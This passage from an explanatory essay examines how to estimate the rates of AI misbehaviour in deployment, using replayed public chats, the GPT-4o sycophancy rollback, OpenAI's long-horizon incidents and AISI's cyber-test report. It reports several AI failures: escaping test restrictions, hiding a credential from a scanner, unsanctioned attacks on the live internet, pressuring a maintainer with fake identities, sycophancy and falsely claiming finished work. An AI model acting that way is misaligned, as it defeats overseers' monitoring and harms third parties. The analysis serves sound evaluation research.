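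A better judge might still find differences. A more useful check replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the misbehavior rates were close to those in the real sessions. All the sessions came from one company's employees, and only sessions for which the company had the complete code were included, so customers' sessions could differ.

### Forecasts from public conversations

An outside auditor can't sample ChatGPT's traffic but can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations and found that the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would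 misbehave more often in 63.9 percent of cases.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 behaviors. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 1 to 110 per 100,000. An auditor can use such a forecast to tell whether a failure is rare or common, but not to confirm that a new model meets a target such as 0.30 percent, unless the forecast is far below the target.

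The errors were much larger, by a factor of about 37, for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. WildChat has few examples of such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replay at a rate similar to the real one. Auditors also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misaligned behaviors from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, with the largest increase for concealed uncertainty.

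In the same study, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Those 11 models ranked almost identically on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

A realist could take this as evidence of a broad trait that shows in both small talk and staged crises. Sheahan and Carroll mention a similar interpretation and a more cautious one, and don't know which is right. The more cautious one is that Petri's total scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, so both tests may count much the same things. The two sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, which would make the rankings agree somewhat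 whatever the cause. An instrumentalist can use the agreement to predict one ranking from the other without choosing between these explanations.

### What one failure shows about a rate

Some evidence about deployed models comes without a sampling plan. Suppose the tutoring assistant has given a million replies, and a student posts a real transcript in which it praises a wrong answer. This refutes the claim that the assistant never does so, but the reviewer's limit of 0.30 percent would still allow 3,000 such replies.

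The transcript sets no upper limit of its own, because other students may have received flattery and kept quiet. If *N* is the number of replies, *p* the rate of flattery and *d* the share of cases that somebody notices and reports, the expected number of reports is

*N* × *p* × *d*.

Ten reports from a million replies would fit a rate of 0.001 percent if students reported every case, and a rate of 1 percent if they reported one case in a thousand. To calculate a rate, the company needs *N* and *d* as well as the number of reports.

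### A rollback without a rate

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 has neither number, but it explains why the tests before release missed the problem. The tests on fixed prompts generally looked good, and the small group of real users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

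OpenAI's measurements may all have been accurate, but none of them was a rate of sycophancy. The trial with real users drew its inputs from the deployment distribution, but OpenAI counted approval, such as a thumbs-up or a preference for one reply over another, and flattery can increase approval. A tester can therefore get the distribution right and still miss a failure by grading for the wrong thing. OpenAI also believes that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

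OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That figure counts users rather than replies, and there is no count of sycophantic replies. The incident shows that the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, but a reader can't tell whether the behavior affected 1 percent of replies or 30 percent.

### Incidents turned into tests

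OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents from limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one, the model got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only internally. In another, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't detect it. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured such behavior. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

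This is a sensible use of incidents because the new tests cover a kind of failure that the old ones missed. But the results don't estimate how often the model fails in use, since the tests start from situations in which it had already failed. Challenging Prompts start the same way, and they predicted the direction of large changes only about half the time. A model could also improve on the known incidents and still fail in new ways. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that better results on these tests led to safer behavior in use, which would answer part of this concern.

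To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. Several weeks could mean a hundred sessions or a hundred thousand, so a reader would need the number of sessions to estimate an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention. That limit would be roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions, provided that the sessions were representative and the monitor would have caught every serious case.

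### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* (2026) gives the total number of runs as well as the number with incidents. In the test, AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

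Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 4.0 to 14.6 percent. AISI reports that two of the 19 actions came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1–15% |
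| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4.0–14.6% |

The overall figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, about 26 would have included unsanctioned actions.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, though agents also broke the rules in runs without this error. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but didn't explain which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI says the configurations it tested aren't commercially available. It can't yet say how far the agents thought the scenario was fictional.

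Even under those conditions, the intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One agent's discovery could therefore account for several of the nine Mythos 5 runs. The 19 actions are also not separate failures, since most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity.

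The figures also have a selection bias that no interval corrects. AISI published them because something went wrong in this test. A fair estimate for its cyber tests in general would include those in which nothing happened. AISI is now checking past tests for similar behavior it may have missed.

Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, or about 2 per 100,000 transcripts. This rate isn't comparable with AISI's 8.2 percent, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action in one difficult challenge, while Anthropic counted successful intrusions across many tests. Anthropic's search left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and when Anthropic scanned those later, it found a fourth incident. Because a search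 can miss incidents, its count is a lower limit on the number of failures in the records.

An incident can also give testers a behavior to measure. In September 2026, AISI reported a new evaluation, run entirely in simulation, of how often models make unsanctioned attacks on software that other people depend on. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, did so more often than previous OpenAI models. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI states that the model is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

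Both findings can be correct, because the two simulations used different tasks and counted different behaviors. The phrase "better aligned" sounds as if it applies to both simulations. OpenAI's figure would be more useful to a company that wanted to use Astra for ordinary coding, and AISI's to one that wanted it to run security tests.
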